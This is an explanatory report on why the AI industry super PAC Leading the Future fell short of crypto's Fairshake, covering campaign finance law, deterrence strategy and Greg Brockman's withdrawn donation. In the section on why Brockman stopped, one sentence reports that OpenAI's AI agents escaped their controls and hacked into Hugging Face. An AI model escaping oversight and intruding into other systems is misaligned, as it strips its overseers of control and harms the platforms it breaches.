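# Why the AI super PAC Leading the Future did not match the success of crypto's Fairshake

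## What Leading the Future is and how a super PAC works

Leading the Future is a political spending group that investors and executives in the US artificial intelligence (AI) industry launched in August 2025 to help elect politicians who share their views on AI law and defeat those who do not. The founders wanted to repeat what a similar group, Fairshake, did for the cryptocurrency industry in the 2024 elections. In mid-October 2026, less than three weeks before the midterm elections, Leading the Future and its affiliates still held more than $20 million. But it had just reported a quarter with no new donations, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026), which described the group as "in dire straits". Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had also backed out of a second donation of $25 million that the group had told reporters to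 expect, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

### The law behind super PACs

A political action committee, or PAC, raises money to influence elections. An ordinary PAC may give some of that money to candidates, and the law limits how much it can accept from each donor. A super PAC gives nothing to candidates and has no such limit. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers federal campaign finance law. According to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, individuals, companies, labor unions and other committees may give a super PAC any amount, but foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations may not give at all.

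In return, a super PAC cannot donate directly to candidates or coordinate with them, as Americans for Financial Reform's *Big Tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections* notes. It can spend a million dollars on television ads urging people to vote for someone, but it cannot give the campaign money or plan the ads with the campaign's staff. Spending that openly supports or opposes a named candidate, without that candidate's involvement, is called an independent expenditure.

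Super PACs date from 2010. That January, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations may spend unlimited sums on messages for or against candidates, provided they act independently of them. The majority reasoned that such spending does not corrupt politicians because it is not coordinated with them. Two months later, a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* and struck down the limits on what individuals may give to groups that make only independent expenditures.

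That summer the FEC applied both rulings in response to a committee's request for an opinion, and said the committee could accept unlimited contributions. Until then, a PAC making independent expenditures could take only $5,000 a year from each person, according to PBS's *New political groups face zero spending and donation limits*. Greg and Anna Brockman each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million on one day in September 2025, 2,500 times the old annual limit.

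*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants the whole framework overturned, disputes the Court's premise. It argues that a super PAC's money can decide whether a newly elected member backs a bill that the donors oppose. Industry super PACs also make the premise look doubtful, because their donors hope politicians will notice who spent the money and adjust.

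### What the public can see, and when

The courts left the disclosure rules in place, so super PACs must still file regular reports. These list everyone who gave more than $200 in the year, what the committee spent, and its cash on hand, which is the money it had left at the end of the reporting period. In an election year, a PAC may file monthly or quarterly. The FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* shows a reporting period that ended on September 30, with the report due on October 15. A gift that arrived on July 1 could therefore stay undisclosed for three and a half months.

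Spending becomes public much faster. The FEC's *48-hour reports* explains that once a committee has spent $10,000 or more on a race, it must report to the agency within two days of the ad's appearance. In the last 20 days before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to one day, as the FEC's *24-hour reports* explains. Each report gives the vendor, amount, purpose and candidate, and someone at the committee certifies under penalty of perjury that the expenditure was independent.

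The difference in speed matters most around election day. The FEC's *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)* gave quarterly filers until December 3, a month after the November 3 election, to report money received between October 15 and November 23. Building the Future, for example, was a late addition to the network. On December 1, the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), a database from Transformer, the publication Hashim and Irwin write for, listed the committee with $2.51 million in spending and no donations, because the donation figure dated from September 30. Similarly, the dry quarter that Leading the Future reported in October covers only July through September, so it doesn't show what came in afterwards.

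The FEC needs four commissioners to act, and on May 1, 2025 it fell below that number. A year later it still could not investigate anyone, issue fines or write rules, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question*. Garrett (2025) explains in a report for the Congressional Research Service that the law stays in force without a quorum and the staff keep working. The filings are therefore still available to read, but filers had less reason to fear the consequences of a bad one.

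Political money can also move through nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which may campaign on issues and do not have to name their donors. Critics call their funds "dark money" for this reason. The crypto industry used super PACs and nonprofits together, and Leading the Future did the same from the start.

### The launch

Leading the Future announced itself on August 25, 2025, with "more than $100 million in initial funding already committed", according to its press release, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). That figure counts pledges, which may differ from the money the super PAC received. The release named as supporters the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Andreessen Horowitz's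 two founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, made the first large contributions, giving $12.5 million each three days before the announcement, according to filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

Leading the Future said its mission was to keep the United States ahead in AI by electing "pro-innovation candidates" from both parties, in primaries as well as general elections. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Three of those states have Democratic legislatures, and California had already passed several AI laws, so the group was probably concerned about regulation by Democratic-led states.

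Two strategists, one from each party, run Leading the Future. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for Republicans, and was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York, both Democrats. He had also been a spokesman for Fairshake since 2023, according to Moore's *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (2025). The resemblance to Fairshake was deliberate. Moore also noted a plan to publish scorecards rating candidates, which a crypto group had done before.

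OpenAI's role is less clear. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had earlier been behind much of the political work of Coinbase, a crypto exchange and major Fairshake donor. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane took part in "initial conversations" about the need for industry-friendly AI policy. Transformer's later *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes Lehane as one of several people who advised on setting up the PAC, its party affiliates and its nonprofit. It also reports that people in AI policy circles believed he had picked Vlasto to co-lead the PAC. When asked, neither OpenAI nor the PAC denied that he had picked Vlasto. Hashim and Irwin write that Lehane "helped found" the group.

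OpenAI describes a more limited involvement. A spokesperson told Transformer that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" and has no current involvement. In its June 1 statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had given to no super PAC, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has "visibility into their operations". These accounts are compatible if Lehane advised at the beginning and then stepped back, but they don't establish how much his advice mattered.

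### The parts of the network

Leading the Future is the lead committee, which receives most of the money and passes funds to affiliated super PACs. A July 2026 filing shows transfers of $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Think Big spends in Democratic contests and American Mission in Republican ones. American Mission registered in August 2025 and Think Big in October, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group.

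Fairshake pioneered this split by party, which lets a Democrat in a primary benefit from a committee that spends only on Democratic races, even though the same donors are paying for ads supporting Republicans elsewhere. Voters who see "Think Big" at the end of an ad learn nothing from the name about AI, venture capital or the other party. They can trace the money back to the lead committee by working through the filings.

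The nonprofit, Build American AI, followed in October 2025. It runs issue ads, which argue for a policy without asking for a vote, and does what it describes as grassroots organizing. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it planned to spend at least $10 million on ads by the following spring and appeared ready to target politicians who wanted to regulate AI at the state level. Its executive director is Nathan Leamer, a former vice president at Targeted Victory. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* found several more alumni of that firm in the network, and a questionnaire in which Build American AI asks candidates for their positions on AI policy.

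Build American AI's funding is in dispute. Leamer told Transformer in May 2026 that OpenAI was one of his four funders. He later said that the "corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, whose PAC pays for his group. Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI. Leamer may have been loosely referring to Brockman's gift to the PAC as OpenAI's. The nonprofit does not have to publish a donor list, so outsiders cannot verify who funds it.

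Build American AI announced the last of the super PACs, Building the Future, on August 31, 2026. It also announced a campaign, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, to defend the construction of data centers, the large computing sites that AI companies depend on. Data centers had become unpopular with many voters. The new super PAC would back candidates for state and federal office, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), though the organizers said at first that they were concentrating on issues rather than races. They argued that voters will accept data centers when the companies cover their own costs, the sites bring in local tax revenue and communities get a choice. The super PAC's ads started in mid-October, and all its recorded spending by December 1 had gone to one candidate, Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate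 in South Carolina.

### One federal framework or many state laws

The central policy issue is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has passed no general AI statute, and states have been writing their own rules. The Nation (2026) describes a surge of state measures since 2025, covering subjects including deepfake videos, chatbot disclosures and consumer protection.

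The AI industry had already tried to stop state regulation through Congress. In 2025 the House passed a version of President Trump's main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported the idea, but the Senate removed it after opposition from both parties (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, 2025). Leading the Future launched in the summer of 2025. In November it began a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws (Newsio, *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, 2025).

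The White House was on the same side. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order commissioning a national framework to remedy what the Pelican Institute's *A Foundation to Build Upon* calls the "growing patchwork" of state rules. The framework, which Best Law Firms' *Proposed Artificial Intelligence Framework Prioritizes National Uniformity* summarizes, calls for preempting "cumbersome" state AI laws. Only Congress could turn this proposal into a statute, so the industry had a large stake in who sat there.

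Leading the Future argues that AI will bring growth, jobs and better products, and will make the country that leads in it richer and more secure. It also argues that companies will build more slowly if they must satisfy fifty different sets of rules, and that China will benefit from the delay. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) attributes this second argument to the industry as a whole. At the launch Moffatt and Vlasto warned of a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". They present themselves as favoring some regulation. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) quotes Vlasto as saying in May 2026 that the candidates they support would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" that creates jobs, beats China and protects the safety of "kids, users and communities".

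Critics reply that the effect of preemption depends on what the federal law contains. If Congress preempts state laws with a standard as demanding as the strictest state's, companies get a single set of rules and residents of that state lose no protection. If the federal standard is weaker, or if there isn't one, preemption removes protections that people already have, which amounts to deregulation. The ten-year moratorium was the extreme case, since it would have blocked state rules without putting federal safety rules in their place. Citation Needed interprets the PAC's aim as a federal framework that would override stronger state rules on consumer protection and liability.

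So the two sides disagree less about whether rules should be uniform than about what they should require, and the PAC was vague about the requirements. Its launch release offered "a clear, high-level policy agenda" but named no obligation that Congress should place on AI developers. The best evidence that the group could accept real obligations came in 2026, when Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, another safety law. Transformer, which reported both endorsements, also gave reasons to discount them. The Illinois bill had already passed when Build American AI endorsed it, and Leading the Future had spent millions of dollars trying to keep the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, out of Congress.

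## How the crypto super PAC Fairshake gained influence in 2024

Cryptocurrency companies began the 2024 election cycle with a bad reputation in Washington. The crypto exchange FTX had collapsed just before the 2022 elections, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the country's largest political donors. The collapse ended the momentum behind crypto legislation and turned many Democrats against the industry, according to Fortune (2024). Fairshake registered with the FEC in 2023, according to FactCheck.org's *Fairshake*. Its main donors were Coinbase, Andreessen Horowitz and Ripple, a payments company. In July 2025 President Trump signed a law the industry wanted, the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to the dollar).

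Fairshake's admirers and critics largely agree that it gained influence through deterrence, which means changing what politicians do by threatening to spend against them. A politician who drops a bill out of fear of Fairshake has been deterred even if the group never runs an ad in her district.

### The Fairshake method

The Fairshake network had more than $85 million to spend by early February 2024, before most of its races began. This was well above what the National Rifle Association and the gun control group Everytown had raised together for their super PACs (Fortune, 2024). Fairshake's donors also publicized their gifts. In late May, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz announced gifts of $25 million each on consecutive days (Schwartz, 2024, *Venture giant a16z ramps up political push with additional $25 million donation*).

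The group then kept politicians uncertain about where it would spend its money. Two Democratic senators who were skeptical of crypto, Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Jon Tester of Montana, faced re-election in states that Trump had won in 2020. In March Vlasto, speaking for Fairshake, said that it had not decided whether to support or oppose either of them. It promised to spend in Montana but did not say which side it would back. Tester later voted for a pro-crypto measure, before Fairshake had bought any ads in Montana. By August Fairshake had announced a campaign against Brown and nothing further in Montana, according to Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024), a critical study by a consumer advocacy group. The threat of spending may have influenced Tester's vote, but he also had to win over a conservative state and may have had other reasons.

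Fairshake spent heavily against a few prominent critics to warn other politicians. It spent about $10 million against Representative Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman in a New York House primary. Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio was the most important target because he chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which handles much of the legislation on crypto. Fairshake first pledged $12 million to support his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno. By election day its Republican affiliate, Defend American Jobs, had spent about $40.1 million, according to Common Dreams (2024), in what became the most expensive Senate race in Ohio's history.

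None of these ads needed to mention crypto. The ads against Porter and Bowman made unflattering claims unrelated to crypto policy, and a $3 million campaign for Jim Justice, a Republican running for the Senate in West Virginia, didn't mention crypto either. Only about 7% of Americans held or used crypto in 2023, according to a Federal Reserve survey cited by Public Citizen, although the industry claimed to speak for a huge bloc of voters. An ad about crypto would have meant little to most viewers, but politicians knew the industry was paying for these ads.

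Fairshake also supported crypto-friendly candidates in both parties. In the general election, it pledged $25 million to 18 House candidates, nine from each party. It also backed two Democrats for the Senate, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, who had both voted for a crypto bill that the Biden administration opposed. Slotkin's Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had become friendlier to crypto and expected the industry's help, but Fairshake's network spent more than $10 million on Slotkin instead, according to *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend on the midterms* (White, 2026). This showed Democrats that a pro-crypto vote could earn them substantial support, but it angered Republicans. Fairshake also lost the support of the Democratic donor Ron Conway over its campaign against Brown.

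Most of the other candidates it backed were likely to win anyway. Duong (2026), writing for Americans for Financial Reform, says Fairshake typically entered the primary of the party likely to win the seat, often to support a candidate who was already ahead. The industry then publicized the results. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said after the election that Washington had learned that being anti-crypto is "a good way to end your career", according to The Block's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong*.

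### How much it spent and how often it won

Published totals for 2024 differ, partly because they measure different things. Public Citizen reported that Fairshake had raised $202.9 million by the end of June. Axios' *Crypto is dominating corporate election spending* (2024) gave a corrected figure of $169 million. Some of the gap may come from double counting, since money transferred between committees in the same network can be recorded as a receipt twice.

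Estimates of the network's spending are closer together. Duong puts it at $131 million across 71 congressional races, White at $130 million, and CoinDesk's *Fairshake* at $139 million. CryptoSlate's *Majority of candidates backed by pro-crypto PACs won the elections* cites a Bloomberg figure of $135 million for pro-crypto PACs generally, more than 60% of which helped Republicans or opposed Democrats.

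Fairshake's leftover money also matters because it lets the PAC threaten to spend in the next election. CoinDesk reported that Fairshake had about $30 million left after the election, plus $73 million in new commitments. White puts the amount carried over at $64 million, which may include some of those commitments.

The spending was uneven. The campaigns against Brown, Porter and Bowman together cost about $52 million, or 40% of Duong's total. That left an average of roughly $1.2 million for each of the other 68 races.

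Fairshake's reputation rests largely on its win rate, the share of its races that had the outcome it sought. PowerMap (2026) applies the often-repeated figure of 91% to the general election. That is hard to reconcile with Jones's count in *Majority Win*, in which 54 of 58 supported candidates won (93%) and only one lost in the general election. The 91% probably includes primaries. In August, Public Citizen counted wins for crypto-backed super PACs in 36 of 42 primaries (86%).

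Whichever figure is right, a win rate is weak evidence of influence unless we know how the candidates would have done without the money. For example, a PAC that backs 50 candidates who are certain to win, and wins five of ten toss-up races, can advertise 55 wins out of 60, or 92%, even if its money didn't change any results.

Fairshake also seems to have avoided races it expected to lose. John Deaton, a crypto lawyer, ran against Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, probably the industry's best-known opponent in Congress. Fairshake largely stayed out, and Deaton lost by nearly 20 points. According to White, the group needed to look powerful and thought the race was unwinnable.

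Backing candidates in safe seats also makes sense for a group that wants favorable laws, because it needs the support of whoever will be in office. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) examined donations to House candidates from 1984 to 1990. Some PACs, mostly industry groups, gave substantial sums to both parties. Candidates who won with more than 60% of the vote received about $182,000 each from these PACs on average, in 2010 dollars, compared with about $133,000 for candidates in close races. Partisan PACs gave more to candidates in close races.

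### How a dozen campaigns could move hundreds of legislators

The economists Chamon and Kaplan tried to explain why industries spend so little on politics compared with what they get from it. The US sugar program was worth more than $1 billion to the sugar industry in 1998, yet the industry's PACs contributed only $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle. They argue that unspent money also influences candidates. A candidate may support an industry to stop it from funding her opponent, and the industry can make the same threat in every race at once. The sugar PACs held $800,000 in reserve. If each of the 435 House races could have attracted all of it, the threats would have added up to $348 million.

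At the time, a PAC could give a candidate no more than $10,000 per cycle across the primary and general elections. With that cap, Chamon and Kaplan's estimate falls to about $48 million. Super PAC spending has no such cap, so the two economists expected *Citizens United* to increase the influence of interest groups, even if the largest groups spent less.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works for a super PAC. A legislator will back a rule if

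benefit of backing it > chance of being targeted × cost of being targeted.

Suppose a fund can pay for 12 serious campaigns and 300 legislators are inclined to back a strict rule on its industry. The fund picks its targets at random from those who back the rule. An attack lowers a legislator's chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. She likes the rule, but few of her voters care about it, so she would give up only half a percentage point of her chance of re-election to support it.

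If all 300 back the rule, each has a 12 in 300, or 4%, chance of being attacked. Her expected loss is 4% of 20 points, or 0.8 points. She is willing to give up only half a point, so she drops the rule. If the other 299 feel the same way, they drop it too, and the fund keeps its money.

Some legislators will care more. Say that one of them would give up two points. She stays while all 300 are with her, but her risk grows as others leave:

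| Legislators still backing the rule | Chance that the fund attacks each one | Expected loss in re-election chances |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4% | 0.8 points |
| 120 | 10% | 2 points |
| 60 | 20% | 4 points |
| 12 | 100% | 20 points |

Once fewer than 120 remain, she leaves too. Her decision depends on what she expects her colleagues to do, and if they all expect each other to give in, most of them will. This is one reason a PAC gains from publicizing its fund and its victories.

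By the same arithmetic, deterrence can fail in two ways. If voters notice the issue and backing the rule gains a legislator five points, all 300 backers can safely keep supporting it, and attacks on 12 of them won't deter the other 288. Deterrence also fails if an attack takes away only five points, because the expected loss with 300 backers is then 0.2 points, and even the legislator with the weakest commitment keeps supporting the rule.

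Real funds target vulnerable critics rather than choosing at random, so a popular incumbent has less to fear than the example implies. But an incumbent in a seat that is safe for their party in November can still lose a primary, and Fairshake spent heavily in primaries.

The threat must also be believable. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, candidates always believe it, so the group never has to carry it out. Fairshake was new and its industry had just been through a scandal, so it had reason to prove that it would spend. On this view, Fairshake spent $40 million in Ohio to warn other senators as well as to try to unseat Brown.

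However, there is little direct evidence for the theory. Chamon and Kaplan concede that explicit threats are hard to document, and they tested their model on direct contributions made long before super PACs existed. Other researchers doubt that political money buys much. In *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder set out the view that donors gain little leverage because contributions are only weakly linked to election results and legislators' decisions.

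### Whether Fairshake caused its results

Each of the three famous defeats has other plausible causes. Trump won Ohio by about 11 points in 2024, while Brown lost by less than four, so Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate despite the $40 million spent against him. The money may have made the difference in a race that close, but a Democrat in Ohio was in serious trouble even without it. Brown would have lost his committee chair even if he had won, because Republicans won 53 Senate seats and would have held the majority without Ohio.

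The case that Fairshake caused Porter's defeat is weaker. In California, the top two candidates in the primary advance, whatever their party. Porter came third with about 15% of the vote, roughly half the share of either Adam Schiff or Steve Garvey. Schiff, a better-funded Democrat, also ran ads that raised the profile of Garvey, a Republican, which helped push Porter out of second place. Fairshake's ads could explain the result only if they had taken away about half of her potential support.

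Bowman had angered pro-Israel groups, which spent several times as much against him as Fairshake did. It is always hard to say who influenced an election, according to Axios' *How Fairshake has shaken out so far* (2024).

To deter other politicians, Fairshake only needed them to believe that it might have caused these defeats. Piper (2026) writes in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the three races probably made many candidates hesitant to propose crypto regulation. The best evidence of such an effect would be in legislators' votes, especially those of Democrats, since most Republicans already favored the industry's bills.

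In May 2024, two months after Porter's defeat, 71 House Democrats voted for FIT21, a bill to move much of crypto oversight from the Securities and Exchange Commission to a smaller agency. Public Citizen counts this as a success for the spending strategy. Fortune (2024) gives more ordinary reasons for the votes. Patrick McHenry, the Republican chair of the House Financial Services Committee, had worked hard for the bill. The Senate had also just passed a narrower crypto measure with the support of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and House Democratic leaders then decided not to press their members to vote no. Fear of Fairshake could have influenced Schumer and the House leaders too, but there is no clear evidence that it did.

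FIT21 never became law, but the GENIUS Act did. It passed the Senate by 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor, and the House by 308 to 122, with 102 Democrats in favor. On the day of that House vote in July 2025, the House also passed the CLARITY Act, a successor to FIT21, with 78 Democratic votes, only seven more than FIT21 had received before Brown's defeat. This small increase doesn't suggest that fear of Fairshake won over many House Democrats after the election. But Trump's family had gone into the crypto business by then, which gave Democrats a new reason to vote no, so Fairshake may have helped to hold support that would otherwise have fallen.

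Shortly before the House votes, a nonprofit linked to Fairshake prepared to release polling from 20 swing districts held by Democrats. Punchbowl News' *Crypto's sniffing around Democratic swing districts* interpreted the planned release as a warning to the party's House leaders.

The most systematic evidence comes from Ferguson et al., a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking on how Democrats voted on the GENIUS Act. Each additional $1,000 from crypto interests was associated with a 0.2% increase in the odds of a yes vote, so $100,000 would correspond to an increase of about 22%. Conservative Democrats and those from districts with more high-income households were also more likely to vote yes. These correlations don't show that the money changed votes, since donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. The analysis could also miss the effect of deterrence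 because it measures money that legislators received. A legislator who voted yes to keep Fairshake out of her race might have received nothing.

Republican control of Washington probably did more for the industry than Fairshake did. Trump had promised to make the country the "crypto capital of the planet", and his party held both chambers of Congress. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans needed some Democrats, and Fairshake's threat to both parties was most useful there. Its success with Democrats was still limited. When the CLARITY Act cleared the Senate Banking Committee in May 2026, all 13 Republicans but only two of the 11 Democrats voted for it, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026).

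### Other industries adopt the model

In a 2024 study, Public Citizen compared Fairshake's fund to a "corporate Death Star hovering over elections". It argued that Fairshake implicitly promised to stay out of a race if both candidates were friendly to crypto. Corporations had long rewarded friends and punished enemies, but usually through groups tied to one party. Public Citizen considered it new for an industry to raise so much directly from companies and openly use the fund to discipline both parties. The group campaigns against corporate political spending and presents the strategy as more effective than the evidence can establish, but its description of the strategy fits what Fairshake did.

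The study also warned that other industries would copy it. Two years later, Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) defined a "corporate supremacist" super PAC as one that puts its business backers' interests ahead of either party or any candidate and is set up to spend in both parties' primaries. It applies the label to Fairshake, to Leading the Future and to Win for America, which online betting companies fund. By the end of March 2026, crypto, technology and betting companies had given $294 million to federal political groups of all kinds, 57% of all the corporate money reported for the midterms.

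Andreessen Horowitz was also a major backer of both the AI and crypto groups, giving crypto PACs about $47 million in the 2024 cycle. By early 2026, White had found only about $25 million from the firm to crypto PACs for the new cycle, and a similar amount to Leading the Future.

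## Brockman's cancelled $25 million and the loss of other donors

Leading the Future's launch figure of more than $100 million consisted almost entirely of two pledges. Andreessen and Horowitz pledged $50 million, and Greg and Anna Brockman pledged another $50 million, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Committees report the money they have received to the FEC, but not pledges, so a donor can drop a pledge without outsiders noticing for months. Pledges still matter to a group that relies on deterrence, because politicians deciding whether to cross it must guess how much it can spend later.

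Both pairs of donors had paid half of their pledges by the end of 2025, but only one pair paid the rest in 2026. Leading the Future had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). These four people had given $50 million of it, so everyone else had given less than $1 million combined.

| Donors | Pledged at launch | Paid in 2025 | Paid by October 2026 |
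|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm | $50 million | $25 million | $50 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

The Brennan Center noted that the Brockmans had no history of political giving on anything like this scale. In September 2025 they also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to a WIRED article quoted on the website Ftrain. The same article said that Greg Brockman didn't consider himself political.

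### From the missed payment to the June message

According to Stan, Leading the Future told the New York Times in February 2026 that the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter. WIRED also reported the pledge that month, citing a person with direct knowledge of it. But the money still had not arrived by the end of the second quarter.

OpenAI was meanwhile trying to separate itself from the PAC. In February its rival Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a group that campaigns for more AI regulation. Lehane told employees in a memo that OpenAI would not do the same. According to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*, he explained that the company would not give to PACs or 501(c)(4) nonprofits because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. Employees could support whomever they liked. The policy was awkward for Brockman, who was both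 OpenAI's president and one of the PAC's largest donors.

Not everyone on OpenAI's staff accepted the distinction between Brockman's money and the company's. Some employees saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stan summarizes. In May they pressed Lehane at a tense meeting to clarify OpenAI's connection to the PAC, one employee told Transformer. They were also unhappy with some of OpenAI's own positions, including its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. OpenAI later dropped its support for that bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger one.

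OpenAI's public denials became firmer that month. A spokesman told the New York Times that the company and the PAC were separate entities. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. The newsletter Obsolete called this the company's sharpest attempt to distance itself. Lehane also told reporters that he disliked some of the PAC's tactics and had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way".

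On June 1 OpenAI published the statement denying that it directed the PAC. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview, according to Lovely (2026) in the Semafor news article *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. The central line was in bold: "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company’s views." OpenAI added that it had no employee-funded PAC and had given nothing to candidates or campaigns, and promised to be open if this changed. It also said that groups working on AI policy should be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing (making a paid campaign look like a spontaneous public one).

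Several employees welcomed this. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked many things he had heard about the PAC. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, pointed out that staff could now show the statement to congressional aides. But the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the industry, accused OpenAI of lying about its part in creating the PAC and noted that the Brockmans had supplied about a third of the $75 million raised so far.

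Within days of the statement, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous X accounts that the watchdog group the Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed. The accounts looked a lot like the astroturfing that OpenAI had just criticized. Transformer then published its account of Lehane's part in setting up the PAC and of the Build American AI director who had called OpenAI a funder.

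Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, also quotes him as saying he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". Brockman wrote that he and his wife had donated $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

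Brockman did not announce this publicly. The July filings showed that the second gift hadn't arrived, but not whether it was late or cancelled. For more than three months, candidates could therefore still assume that Leading the Future had another $25 million coming. On September 30, Theodore Schleifer and Mike Isaac reported the reversal in the New York Times and published the Slack message. Maxwell Zeff and Laura J. Nelson also covered it in the Wall Street Journal. The Brockmans' representative and the PAC declined to comment to the Times.

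### Why Brockman stopped

Lovely's article, based on internal Slack messages, appeared two days later. Its headline gives the most popular explanation, that employees forced Brockman to back down. *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (Emarat Al Youm, 2026), an Emirati newspaper's report on the leaks, describes a successful revolt by employees and researchers and says that Brockman gave in for fear of losing talent to Anthropic. That fear would have been reasonable, because Anthropic hires from the same small pool of researchers and was funding the other side of this political fight. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a wider revolt at the leading AI companies that autumn.

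Brockman also said in a May interview that he didn't agree with all of the PAC's spending decisions, according to the Wall Street Journal. In June he told staff that the PAC had become a distraction. He did not explicitly say that either complaint was why he stopped giving.

The distraction and the staff pressure are hard to tell apart, since Leading the Future distracted people at OpenAI largely because many of them objected to it. "Distraction" may just be a polite word for the revolt. Calling it a distraction also let Brockman stop without saying that the PAC was wrong or that his employees had changed his mind.

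His doubts about the spending are a more independent explanation, and the dates give it some support. Leading the Future expected the second payment by the end of March, but the tense meeting with Lehane took place in May and the Slack message followed in June. The revolt can explain why the payment never came, but it explains less well why it was already late. Brockman may have had misgivings in the winter, or he may just have been slow to pay. Employees may also have been complaining since February, when Lehane felt the need to write to them about political donations.

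A third possibility is that the PAC had also become a liability outside OpenAI. Yildirim attributes the reversal to an intense backlash and mentions an open letter in which more than 100 Democratic campaign workers urged party leaders to refuse the PAC's money. She also describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July, in which the company's AI agents escaped their controls and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The letter and the incident both came after the June message, so neither could have caused the original decision. Brockman had left himself room to change his mind with the words "at this time", but the two events may have made that harder.

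OpenAI's shift on policy fits the timing better. By early June the company had endorsed SB 315 and was saying that strong state laws could set the standard for a federal one. Leading the Future had spent the previous autumn campaigning to override state laws, so Brockman would have been paying for a campaign that his company was moving away from. The PAC was starting to move too, with its endorsement of New York's RAISE Act. Brockman didn't explain "turn the ship", but he may have meant that he hoped to push the PAC further in that direction.

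The evidence for these events varies in quality. The $25 million that the Brockmans gave is in the FEC's records, and OpenAI's June statement is public. Brockman expressed his doubts about the spending in an interview. The Slack message was leaked to the press, but the Times obtained the text and published it under his name. The evidence for the pledge is what the PAC told reporters and what an unnamed source told WIRED. The account of the May meeting comes from one employee whom Transformer did not name.

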